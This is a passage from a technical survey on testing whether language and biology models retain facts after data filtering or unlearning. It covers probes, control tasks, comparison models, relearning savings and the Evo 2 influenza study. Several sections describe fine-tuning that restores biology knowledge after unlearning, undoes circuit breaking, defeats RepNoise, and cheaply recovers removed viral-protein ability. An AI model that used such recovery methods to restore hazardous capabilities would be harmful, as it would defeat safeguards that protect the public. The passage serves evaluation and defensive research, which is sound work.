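With a retrained model, it makes sense to fit the probe on facts whose documents stayed in the training data and test it on the withheld facts. The probe then learns how right and wrong answers differ when the model knows the answer, and its training labels contain no withheld facts.

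### What a probe can learn from its labels

Keeping the training and test facts separate doesn't fully solve the problem, because facts of the same kind resemble one another. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed this with a similar method, training the prompt while leaving BERT unchanged. For each of 41 relations, such as place of birth, they replaced the words of the question with trainable vectors and adjusted them on 800 facts to make BERT fill in the right answers. On other facts, the trained prompts were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 31.1% for handwritten prompts.

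Some of such a gain can come from patterns in the training facts, although it was usually taken as evidence that BERT knew more than the handwritten prompts had revealed. That interpretation assumed that learning Dante was born in Florence, for example, would not help a prompt find where John Donne was born. Zhong and colleagues tested this assumption with two simple classifiers that had seen only the training facts. One always gave the most common answer for the relation and was right 17.3% of the time. The other also used the words in the subject's name and reached 24.6%. It reached 62.0% for manufacturers, where names such as "Chevrolet Impala" contain the answer. Trained prompts even drew some right answers from a copy of BERT with random parameters, mostly by making it give the most common answer.

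The researchers then separated out the 31% of benchmark facts that a model could predict from the training facts alone. The trained prompts beat the handwritten ones by 34 points on these facts and by 9 points on the rest. Even the 9-point gain may overstate what BERT knew, since Zhong and colleagues could not rule out subtler patterns.

A probe for places of death can learn similar patterns, for example that people with Italian names often died in Rome. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that probes trained to find the right option in multiple-choice questions consistently beat the models' own answers. The models may have had knowledge that they didn't use, but a probe trained on a benchmark could also learn its quirks, such as right answers being longer.

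### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn from labels alone. They probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech. From the hidden state of a word, the probe had to choose among 45 tags, such as singular noun. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so the probe had to memorize them word by word. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

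| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network did no better than the linear probe on the real tags, but it could memorize almost any labels. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, which is a good reason to keep probes linear.

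The control needs changes to work on withheld facts. Most of Hewitt and Liang's test words also occurred in the training text, so memorizing helped. If the researcher splits the data by fact, no test fact occurs in training, so a probe trained on random labels will score at about chance. This would happen even if the real probe relied entirely on Italian names, so the chance score doesn't rule that out.

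A better control shuffles the labels in a way that preserves the shortcut but removes any other information. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict success from hidden states at different positions in a model's reasoning. Success rates differ between positions, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among hidden states from the same position. All 50 real probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other. For places of death, a researcher could shuffle the labels among pairs that name the same city. The probe could then still learn that "London" is often the right answer, but not which people died there.

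Shuffling should also happen more than once, since a single shuffle can give a misleading result by chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports ten shuffles on models from three training runs. On a task where guessing scores 50%, the average control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%.

A low control score depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, however. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random parameters. A probe can memorize random tags more easily when the hidden states identify each word clearly. Two models can therefore differ in selectivity even if neither knows more than the other.

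### Comparison models

Running the same probe on an untrained network, with the same architecture and random parameters, shows how well the probe can do using only the words of the question and its own labels. This control doesn't require training another network, but it probably sets the baseline too low, because a trained network makes patterns in the labels easier to use even when it hasn't learned the facts. One of the prompt-training methods that Zhong and colleagues tested got nothing right on an untrained BERT, yet on the trained BERT it found prompts that gave the most common answer over 95% of the time for six relations.

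The stricter comparison is with a trained model that never saw the facts. Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 pairs of people and cities, half of them right, after withholding the places of death. The comparison model comes from the same training set-up, except that the researcher also removed every page that mentions these people. All the numbers here are invented:

| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Retrained model | 68% |
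| Retrained model, labels shuffled within each city | 55% |
| Model that never saw the facts | 64% |

The probe reaches 68%, which is 18 points above the chance baseline of 50%. The shuffled labels show that 5 of those points come from some cities being right more often than others, which leaves a selectivity of 13 points. A fresh probe on the model that never saw the facts reaches 64%, perhaps because names hint at nationality and nationality hints at the city. Only the remaining 4 points depend on what the retrained model read about these particular people. They could come from statements that the filter missed or from indirect clues, such as where someone worked.

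Even the 4-point gap is uncertain. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference between two accuracies of this size is about 2.1 points, so the gap is just under two standard errors. It would be even less certain if several pairs concerned the same person.

Researchers who can't train such a model can look for facts that no model could have seen. *LUMOS* does this with OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. Without solved examples in the prompt, linear probes scored 71% to 83% on facts from the training data and 51% to 64% on events after the models' release. So a probe can score as high as 64% on facts that the model never learned. However, the two sets contain different questions, and *LUMOS* excluded every later event that any of the models answered correctly even once. This removed facts that the models might already have known, but it may also have left unusually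 hard questions.

A comparison can also hide a real difference if the two models mostly know the same things. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or another model's. On factual questions, the other model's hidden states worked about as well for two of the three models. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of these questions. When the same probes were tested only on questions where the models disagreed, those using the model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5%. This suggests reporting results separately for withheld facts that the unfiltered model knows and the comparison model does not, since any residual knowledge should show up there.

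### Knowledge that a model doesn't express

*Inside-Out* measures whether models know facts that they don't express. Given pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, it defines knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can use its hidden states. If the internal score ranks more pairs correctly, the model has what *Inside-Out* calls hidden knowledge.

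One of their examples asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called B58, which makes the question harder. With two correct and four incorrect answers, there are eight pairs. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Score | Volvo | Volvo Buses | BMW | BMW Group | BMW engines | Stellantis | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.012 | ≈0 | 0.761 | 0.001 | ≈0 | ≈0 | 3 of 8 |
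| The same, corrected for length | 0.110 | 0.001 | 0.873 | 0.114 | 0.036 | 0.041 | 2 of 8 |
| The model's verdict when asked if the answer is correct | 0.926 | 0.980 | 0.941 | 0.980 | 0.245 | ≈0 | 5 of 8 |
| Linear probe | 0.080 | 0.465 | 0.024 | 0.065 | 0.028 | 0.002 | 8 of 8 |

The probe gives every answer a probability below 50%, but it ranks both correct answers above all the others. Ranking the answers to one question is a stricter test than judging single answers to many questions. A probe could do well on the second test by detecting whether the model is unsure, without detecting any knowledge of the right answer.

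The researchers tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. They chose relations that are hard to guess and have one clear answer. They left out place of death, which is also hard to guess, because an answer can name a city, a state or a country. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer and 1,000 samples, had another language model judge which were correct, and added the right answer if it was missing. The definition averages over every wording of a question, but they used only one to limit computation.

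The probe was trained on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly. Each was paired with its correct answer and one wrong answer sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. Training on questions that the model couldn't answer might have taught the probe to recognize unfamiliar questions instead of wrong answers. The layer was chosen using a separate set of about 200 questions. Halving the training set made little difference, so the probe probably had enough examples.

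The probe ranked more pairs correctly than any external score for all three models and all four relations. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma, where a rise from 50% to 70% of pairs would count as 40%. The best external score was always the model's judgment of a proposed answer, so the gap would have been wider against cloze scoring alone.

On 56% of the questions, all of the sampled answers were wrong. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 tries. Counting only the cases where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1% lowers this to 7.2%. If a model gives an answer 0.3% of the time, the chance that it never appears in 1,000 samples is only about 5%, so these answers must be very rare. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest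 raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

This is a warning to researchers who test a retrained model by free generation, because a fact can be missing from every answer and still leave a trace in the hidden states. But *Inside-Out* includes no model trained without the facts, so it can't show how much of the probe's success comes from knowledge of them. The probe may have learned to prefer tidy names, because the correct answers in its training data matched a database's spelling exactly, while the wrong ones came from unusually random sampling. The right answer that the researchers added by hand also had the database's spelling, so such a preference would favor it. They removed questions that contained the full answer, but a question about the "Volvo B58" still hints at the answer "Volvo Buses". Such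 name patterns help less with questions about spouses, and the probe beat the external scores there too.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that much of the hidden knowledge reported in the literature is already visible in a model's output probabilities. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model always answered "yes". A probe tested on types of argument it hadn't seen reached an AUC of 0.964, while the difference between the model's log-probabilities for "yes" and "no" reached 0.887. The model tended to rank valid conclusions higher but was biased towards "yes", and moving the cut-off raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. With a model of 8 billion parameters, the gap was smaller, with an AUC of 0.989 for the probe and 0.980 for the log-probability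 difference.

A general bias towards "yes" can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because it would raise the scores of all the answers to a question without changing their order. A more relevant result of theirs is that, when models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness better than the hidden states of a 4-billion-parameter model (AUC 0.947 against 0.818). Those models often failed by writing fragments, which are easier to spot than a wrong name. Still, a researcher should check whether a probe beats both the model's own probabilities and a classifier that sees only the answer.

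### Evo 2

Evo 2 is a language model that predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants, out of its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested whether the hidden states of the 7-billion-parameter version could still predict a property of such viruses. They used 369 records of influenza A strains, each with one number from published tests in mice. They fitted a linear regression on 37 records and tested it on the other 332.

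The predictions at the best layer had a correlation of 0.46 with the measured values, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation between strains. As a control, the researchers ran the same test on Llama 3.1 8B, a text model that has hidden states of the same size but was not trained on DNA. Evo 2's best correlation was 77% higher than Llama's, which puts Llama's at about 0.26. Wei and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 probably acquired the knowledge during pretraining despite the filter. They also call the signals in their study modest and not readily exploitable.

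The correlation of 0.46 is unlikely to be due to chance in which strains were tested, since its standard error on 332 records is about 0.04. It could be slightly inflated if the researchers picked the layer that scored best on the test strains. Villuri and colleagues avoided this by choosing the layer using only the training data. But picking the layer by test score would have helped Llama too, so it doesn't explain the gap between the models.

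The comparison with Llama shows that training on DNA helps, but not which DNA matters. Evo 2 could have learned general features of genes from the large amount of permitted DNA in its training data. Those features may be enough to tell families of influenza strains apart, and the probe could then learn from its 37 labels which families tend to have high values. The 37 labelled strains may also have included close relatives of the test strains, which would be like training a probe on a reworded test question. Neither explanation requires Evo 2 to have seen an excluded sequence. Similarly, a language model could learn from permitted text that a name sounds German, and a probe could learn from its labels that German physicists of a certain generation often died in America.

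The result is therefore evidence of information that a probe can use, but it doesn't establish residual knowledge from data that the filter missed. Other versions of Evo 2, tested with the same probe, could help decide:

| Comparison model | What a score of about 0.46 would suggest |
|---|---|
| Evo 2 with random parameters | The sequences and the probe's labels are enough, without any training on DNA |
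| Evo 2 trained on the full data | The excluded sequences add nothing that this probe can read |
| Evo 2 trained on data with a stricter filter | Excluded sequences that the original filter missed are not the source |

The model trained on the full data is the most important of these, because it shows whether the probe can measure the effect of the filter. If it also scored 0.46, the probe would be detecting something that both models learned from permitted DNA, and the score would not be evidence that the filter had failed. This may be the case, since Wei and colleagues found that further training on influenza sequences raised the best correlation by only about 5%. But that was a short run on an already trained model, so it is a weak substitute for pretraining on the full data.

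If the model trained on the full data scored much higher, say 0.7, the filter would have removed something the probe can detect. The remaining 0.46 could come from missed sequences or from permitted DNA, and we would need the model with the stricter filter to tell which. A clear drop below 0.46 would point to missed sequences, provided the stricter filter hadn't also removed much of the permitted DNA.

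## Relearning speed

A probe reads the hidden states that a model computes for a particular text, but a fact can be stored in the model's parameters without appearing in those states. Relearning tests check for such a fact by training the model further. They rest on an observation about human memory that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus made in the 1880s. He could relearn a forgotten list of syllables in less time than he had needed to learn it, and he used the time saved to measure what he had retained.

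### Savings

For a language model, the same measure compares the model under test with one that never saw the facts:

savings = 1 − (steps the model needs) / (steps a never-exposed model needs)

A step is one update of the model's parameters. Suppose researchers train three models on sentences that state 100 withheld places of death, including Einstein's, and count the steps until each model answers 90 of the 100 questions correctly. The numbers are invented:

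| Model | Steps | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw the facts | 50 | 0% |
| Retrained without the supporting documents | 40 | 20% |
| Trained on the full data, then unlearned | 8 | 84% |

The unlearned model needs so little training that it probably still held most of the facts beforehand. The retrained model's 20% is harder to interpret, because the model may already hold a few of the facts or vague information about all of them, such as the country. With one run per model, the ten-step difference could also be noise.

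The never-exposed model must otherwise resemble the model under test. A network with random parameters would have to learn English before it could learn where a person died. If such a network needed 500 steps and were used as the baseline, the never-exposed model in the table would show savings of 90% without having seen any of the facts.

Researchers have often counted relearning steps without a reference model for comparison. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) defines relearning time as the number of passes through the removed data that an unlearned model needs to regain its original accuracy on that data. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that such a count has no reliable baseline. If a model recovers in 8 steps, nobody can tell whether it still had the facts or just learns facts of this kind quickly. Researchers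 who retrain models from scratch can train a reference model in the same way to provide the baseline.

### What to train on

The meaning of a correct answer after further training depends on the training text:

| Training text | Example | What a correct answer about Einstein shows |
|---|---|---|
| The withheld facts | "Einstein died in Princeton" | Nothing by itself, because the training supplied the answer. Only the speed is informative. |
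| Other facts from the same set | "Charles Darwin died in Downe" | The model already held the fact, provided that the other facts give no clue to it. |
| Unrelated text | Ordinary web pages | The model already held the fact but was not giving it. |

Training on other facts or on unrelated text suits unlearned models best, because it can undo whatever stops them from answering. A retrained model hasn't been trained to withhold answers, but practice on other facts may still help if it is a small base model that can't yet handle the question format. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned models like this on general multiple-choice questions before testing them on medicine.

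### Training on other facts

Deeb and Roger introduced this design to test whether unlearning removes a fact from a model's parameters or only makes it harder to reach. They define removal by comparing worlds in which the answer differs. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and a model trained in a world where it was founded in 1949 would have somewhat different parameters. Unlearning has removed the fact if the parameters afterwards no longer differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. In symbols, I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where U(θ) is the parameters after unlearning, Y is the answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another.

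Nobody can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a test:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that nobody could infer from one another.
2. Apply unlearning to all of them.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on four fifths of the facts.
4. Ask it about the remaining fifth.

The fine-tuning data omits the remaining fifth of the facts, so correct answers about them must come from what the parameters still held. The method works if unlearning suppressed all the facts in a similar way, because undoing the suppression for some of them then undoes it for the rest.

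Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with three sets of facts from its pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from MMLU, and questions from WMDP, the benchmark that O'Brien and colleagues used. Some WMDP questions rely on the same facts, so they filtered the set strictly, keeping only 785 of 3,260 questions. Most of the questions they dropped did not overlap. They fine-tuned on 628 of the remaining questions and tested on the other 157, then repeated each experiment with a different fifth held out for testing. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but fine-tuned and tested with four-option questions, so that the result would not depend on one format.

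Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods. GradDiff and RMU appeared earlier in the multilingual experiments, and the third method trained the model on wrong answers. They report a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning / accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods and all three sets, counting only unlearning that did little damage to the model's accuracy on other material. On the set of years, recovery stayed high even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25%.

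The recovery rate does not correct for guessing. If the original model scores 80% on four-option questions, a model that guesses at random gets 25% right and so has a recovery rate of 31%. A recovery rate of 88% would then mean an accuracy of about 70%. Correcting for guessing lowers that accuracy to 61% and the original model's to 73%, which gives a recovery rate of 83%. The conclusion still holds, but the correction matters more when the recovery rate is low.

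The test also depends on the facts being independent. Deeb and Roger checked this with invented people who had random names and random birth years, so knowing that Aidan Li was born in 1965 doesn't help a model work out anyone else's birth year. They gave the usual fine-tuning to a copy of Llama that had never seen any of these birth years. Its highest accuracy on the held-out people was 31.2%, which is the empirical floor for this set. Some of the six points above chance may come from keeping the best result over several learning rates and passes through the data. The sets from pretraining have no such floor, because there is no copy of Llama that never read about Juan Carlos I becoming king of Spain. For the independence of those facts, the researchers relied on their own judgment and on wrong options close to the right year, such as 1973 and 1978 for 1975.

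The birthdays gave a different result from the other sets. Deeb and Roger taught the model the birthdays by fine-tuning, then unlearned them. RMU's recovery rate was still high, but GradDiff and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. If the original model scored around 90%, a model that had never seen the birthdays would have a rate of about 35%, so these two methods may have removed the facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does, which makes them easier to erase. Tests on invented facts that researchers add by fine-tuning may therefore overstate how well unlearning works.

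An earlier version of the paper reported that fine-tuning did recover the birthdays. Some of the random names in that version appeared twice with different years. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and the recovery disappeared for both methods.

They also built a harder case, in which the model stopped giving some birthdays but still gave others. They trained the first half of the network's layers on the birthdays until accuracy reached 98%. They then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the information had to remain in the first. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and 82% on the others. Fine-tuning quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%.

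Recovering the facts in this test is strong evidence that the model held them, but failing to recover them is weaker evidence that it did not. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could prevent recovery without removing anything if it hid each fact in a different part of the network.

Places of death fit the test poorly because they are not random. If the fine-tuning facts include several members of the Institute for Advanced Study who died in Princeton, a model can guess that Einstein died there too. The never-exposed model therefore needs the same fine-tuning, and only accuracy above its score counts as evidence of retained knowledge.

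### Why unrelated text restores answers

Fine-tuning on ordinary web pages can be enough. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) unlearned biology in two models, using RMU and a method called LLMU that trains the model to give the unwanted text a lower probability. They then trained the models on general web text. The table shows accuracy on biology questions with four options:

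| Model and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After training on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, LLMU | 64.6% | 7.4% | 64.7% |
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 64.6% | 9.7% | 59.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, LLMU | 69.6% | 11.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 69.6% | 13.6% | 69.5% |

The last column gives scores after 1,000 steps, but in most cases 100 were enough. The scores after unlearning were suspiciously low, below the 25% that guessing would give, because the models had largely stopped answering. When they did answer, they were right between 34% and 57% of the time.

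Doshi and Stickland had no model that had never learned biology to compare against, but random web pages could hardly have taught either model so much of it in 100 steps. O'Brien and colleagues made that comparison by training their filtered models on general Wikipedia text, and the models' scores on the biology benchmark did not change. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking. This is the clearest result from training on unrelated text, since it distinguishes a model that never learned the material from one that learned it but no longer shows it.

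*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) challenges the evidence for the usual view that retraining works better when its topic is closer to the forgotten material. An earlier benchmark had compared closely related, loosely related and unrelated text after one pass through each collection, but the collections differed in size, so some models trained for more steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training. When Yoon and colleagues gave every collection the same number of steps and used the best score during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, meaningless filler text (*Lorem ipsum*) did about as well as text about the characters.

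The researchers suspected that the form of the fine-tuning sentences mattered more than their subject. They took a model trained on TOFU's 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them. They then fine-tuned it on one of two sets of questions and tested whether it could give an unlearned author's full name from the place and date of birth. One set asked about other facts, such as birthplaces, for the same ten authors, and the other asked for the full names of different authors in nearly the same words as the test. The questions about different authors consistently restored more of the forgotten names. After one of the unlearning runs, the questions about the same authors restored none of the names, however long the fine-tuning lasted.

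Yoon and colleagues found that fine-tuning on sentences with the same form as the forgotten ones changes the model's parameters in much the same direction as fine-tuning on the forgotten ones. Unlearning had apparently taught the model to avoid sentences of that form, and training on other examples of it reversed this. If so, fine-tuning on "Charles Darwin died in Downe" would do more to restore an unlearned "Albert Einstein died in Princeton" than fine-tuning on a page about Einstein's violin. When the researchers paraphrased the facts in many different forms before unlearning them, fine-tuning restored much less.

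*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which training on one text changes a model's predictions for another when the two are strongly coupled, even if they share no facts. Its assumptions hold only for knowledge acquired in fine-tuning, so it applies better to TOFU's fictitious authors than to the biology that Doshi and Stickland's models had learned in pretraining.

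### Models trained without the data

O'Brien and colleagues also trained their filtered models on scientific text about the topic the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the models resisted this training more than ten times as long as any unlearned model they tested. Those tokens equal 0.06% of the 550 billion used in pretraining. A later study of protein models describes 10,000 steps as the training needed to recover the lost performance, so the figure is better read as a rough indication of how long the models resist than as a limit they withstood.

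The result is consistent with the filtered models lacking the knowledge and having to learn it from scratch. But it doesn't let us calculate savings, because the experiment has no less-exposed model to compare them with. If the filtered models had kept a fifth of what the filter was meant to remove, the curves could still have looked much the same. A comparison with a model trained under a much stricter filter would help.

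Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical articles until each one predicted such articles as well as the unfiltered model did. They also applied RMU to an unfiltered model and fine-tuned it in the same way. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed the fewest tokens. If the model trained with token removal serves as the never-exposed reference, the savings work out as follows:

| Model | Tokens needed, relative to RMU | Savings |
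|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 1 | 92% |
| Document filter | 1.5 | 88% |
| Loss masking | 3 | 77% |
| Token removal | 13 | 0% |

By this measure, the document-filtered model appears to know almost as much as a model that read all the medical text and then unlearned it. It may really have some of that knowledge, since medical phrases remained in the pages the filter kept. But the model trained with token removal had seen placeholders instead of medical terms, so it also had to learn the vocabulary. The savings therefore measure familiarity with medical language as well as knowledge of medical facts.

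Before fine-tuning, the RMU model predicted medical text much worse than the filtered models did. During fine-tuning, its loss dropped almost immediately, while theirs fell gradually. A test before fine-tuning would have ranked it as having the least medical knowledge.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on models that read chains of amino acids instead of words. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins, especially at larger sizes, but barely affected their predictions of other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed protein families then restored almost all of the lost performance, at a computing cost of $47 to $79 for the largest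 models.

The fine-tuning data supplied knowledge of viral proteins, so the filtered models' quick recovery does not show that they had kept any. The experiment measures how fast a model with a good general grasp of proteins learns about a new group of them. Filtering can therefore remove the knowledge completely and still be easy to reverse.

### Learning what the model never saw

The protein models illustrate the main weakness of savings as a measure, which is that related knowledge makes new facts easier to learn. A model that has read about Einstein's house in Princeton, his colleagues there and his last years at the institute will need very few steps to learn that he died there, while a model trained without any page that mentions him will need more. The first model would show large savings even if no remaining document said where he died.

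In some systems, the facts come back without any teaching. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, studied knowledge-graph embeddings, which represent people, places and the relations between them as lists of numbers, and use these to score whether a fact is likely to be true. The facts in such a graph predict one another. When the researchers retrained an embedding without certain facts and then continued training it on other true facts, it ranked the withheld ones higher than before. They therefore count only the recovery beyond that of the retrained model:

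leakage = (rise in the unlearned model) − (rise in the retrained model)

The unlearned and retrained models receive the same further training. If the score for withheld facts rises by 12 points in the unlearned model and by 5 in the retrained one, the leakage is the difference, 7 points. A researcher without the retrained model would have reported 12. Even after subtracting the retrained model's gain, a model unlearned with one method regained about as much as the method had removed.

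Results from image classifiers show that a relearning test can mislead without a comparison to models that never saw the withheld data. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports results for a classifier retrained ten times, each time without one class of images. Every retrained classifier scored 0% on its missing class. A published relearning attack then raised that accuracy to between 39% and 86%, with an average of 70%. The same attack reached an average of 59% on classifiers that had been trained on the class and then altered by an unlearning method. Higher accuracy after the attack therefore didn't mean that a model had retained more of the class. The paper's own attack raised the retrained classifiers to only 23%, so much of the apparent recovery came from the published attack itself.

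Further training can raise a score without supplying any correct facts. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on generated biology documents with false content, hoping to bury any knowledge the models had left. This often raised the benchmark score instead. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biological concepts, which helped them exploit cues in the questions. In another experiment, changes to the models' hidden states raised multiple-choice scores but not cloze scores, which also suggests better guessing. If a relearning test raises only multiple-choice scores, the rise may therefore reflect better guessing rather than recovered knowledge.

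### Learning rate, units and criterion

The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step. If it is too low, every model appears to lack the facts, and if it is too high, a model can lose other abilities before it learns them. The best rate may also differ between models, so using one rate for all of them is simpler but can reverse their ranking. Rathi and Radford chose, for each model, the rate that reached the target in the fewest steps. Deeb and Roger tested a model modified with RepNoise, a method meant to make fine-tuning harder. By searching widely over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much as they did by fine-tuning the original model.

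The same search gives the model more chances to reach the target by luck. Taking the best of many wordings has this problem, and so does taking the best score during training, as Yoon and colleagues do. The never-exposed model should therefore get the same search.

Measuring relearning in steps, tokens or computation can also lead to different conclusions. Maiwald and colleagues found that recovery took roughly 4 units of computation in their model of 650 million parameters and between 14 and 24 in their model of 3 billion. But the larger model has 4.6 times as many parameters, so each token takes about 4.6 times as much computation to process, which may explain the whole increase. The figure for the larger model is so imprecise because the researchers scored that model at only four points during fine-tuning. If they had calculated savings from those points, the result would also have been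 imprecise.

Estimates of relearning speed vary most with the criterion for relearning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models of up to a billion parameters without medical documents. After about 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, their largest filtered model predicted medical articles as well as the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted relearning through fine-tuning on 3,000 times as much text. Their models were larger and the topic was different, but the measure probably matters more, because loss also reflects vocabulary and style, which a model can learn quickly. For a single fact such as Einstein's place of death, the target should be a correct answer, or a fixed probability for "Princeton", rather than a low loss on biographies.

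### Slow relearning without ignorance

Glarou and Jaggi wanted to make medical knowledge harder to acquire than filtering alone does. They removed the most medical fifth of the corpus. After every 50 steps of normal training on the rest, they took one step that pushed the model away from predicting a selection of the removed documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model needed to match the unfiltered model's predictions of medical articles:

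| Parameters | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then RMU | Document filter with suppression | Suppression relative to document filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

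The suppressed models had processed medical documents, though only during training that pushed them away from such text, and the filtered models had not. Yet at the largest size the suppressed model needed 20 times as much text to learn as the filtered model did. Savings do not measure knowledge in this comparison. The suppressed model's savings are about −1,900% if the filtered model is the reference, and the filtered model's savings are 95% if the suppressed model is the reference. From the second figure, a researcher might conclude that the filter had left nearly everything in place.

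Glarou and Jaggi leave open why suppressed models learn more slowly. The models may have less residual knowledge, or their hidden states may represent medical text in a way that makes it harder to learn. The advantage also shrinks when measured by the probability of correct answers to medical questions. By that measure, the suppressed model stayed behind the document-filtered model throughout fine-tuning but had caught up with the token-filtered model by the end.

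A poor score before fine-tuning did not predict slow relearning either. One version of the method used the same running averages of past updates for ordinary training and suppression, while another kept separate averages. At the smallest size, the loss on medical articles rose by 11.0 with shared averages and by 0.5 with separate ones, but both versions needed about 1.6 times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone.

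In smaller systems too, how fast a network relearns something can be a poor guide to whether it still knows it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned a network on an artificial grammar with some rules missing, then measured how long the network took to relearn them. Relearning became slower while a linear probe could still read the rules from the hidden states almost perfectly. After the longest fine-tuning, the network relearned some of the rules more slowly than a network with random parameters did. *UNO* (2025) tested image generators and found that every unlearned model regained less of a forgotten class than a retrained model did on handwritten digits, but more on faces.

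Slow relearning is therefore good evidence of ignorance only if nothing else has made the model slow to learn. Data filtering alone is unlikely to make a model resist learning, but a developer may combine it with suppression. A researcher can check for resistance within a single model by teaching it some true answers and some false ones. Albert Einstein and Kurt Gödel both died in Princeton, so one copy of the retrained model could learn that Einstein died in Princeton and Gödel in New York, while another copy learned that Einstein died in New York and Gödel in Princeton. Over many such pairs, a general resistance to learning would slow the true and false answers alike. If the model learned the true ones faster, it would have some information that favoured them, though this could be an indirect clue such as where the two men worked. Running the same pairs on a never-exposed model would show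 how much of the difference comes from such clues and from the answers' popularity.

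## Checking the tests on models whose knowledge is known

Every test described so far can miss a fact that the model knows or flag one that it doesn't. Researchers can measure how often each mistake happens by running the test on models known to have a fact and on models known to lack it. The share of known facts that the test detects is its *sensitivity*. The share of unknown facts that it flags as known is its *false-alarm rate*.

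### What a flagged fact is worth

Suppose a retrained model still knows 100 of 1,000 withheld facts, and a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. The numbers are invented:

| | Flagged as known | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model knows the fact | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Model lacks the fact | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

The model knows 90 of the 360 flagged facts, so a flag raises the probability that it knows a fact from 10% to only 25%. The test is much better at ruling knowledge out, since the model knows only 10 of the 640 unflagged facts (1.6%).

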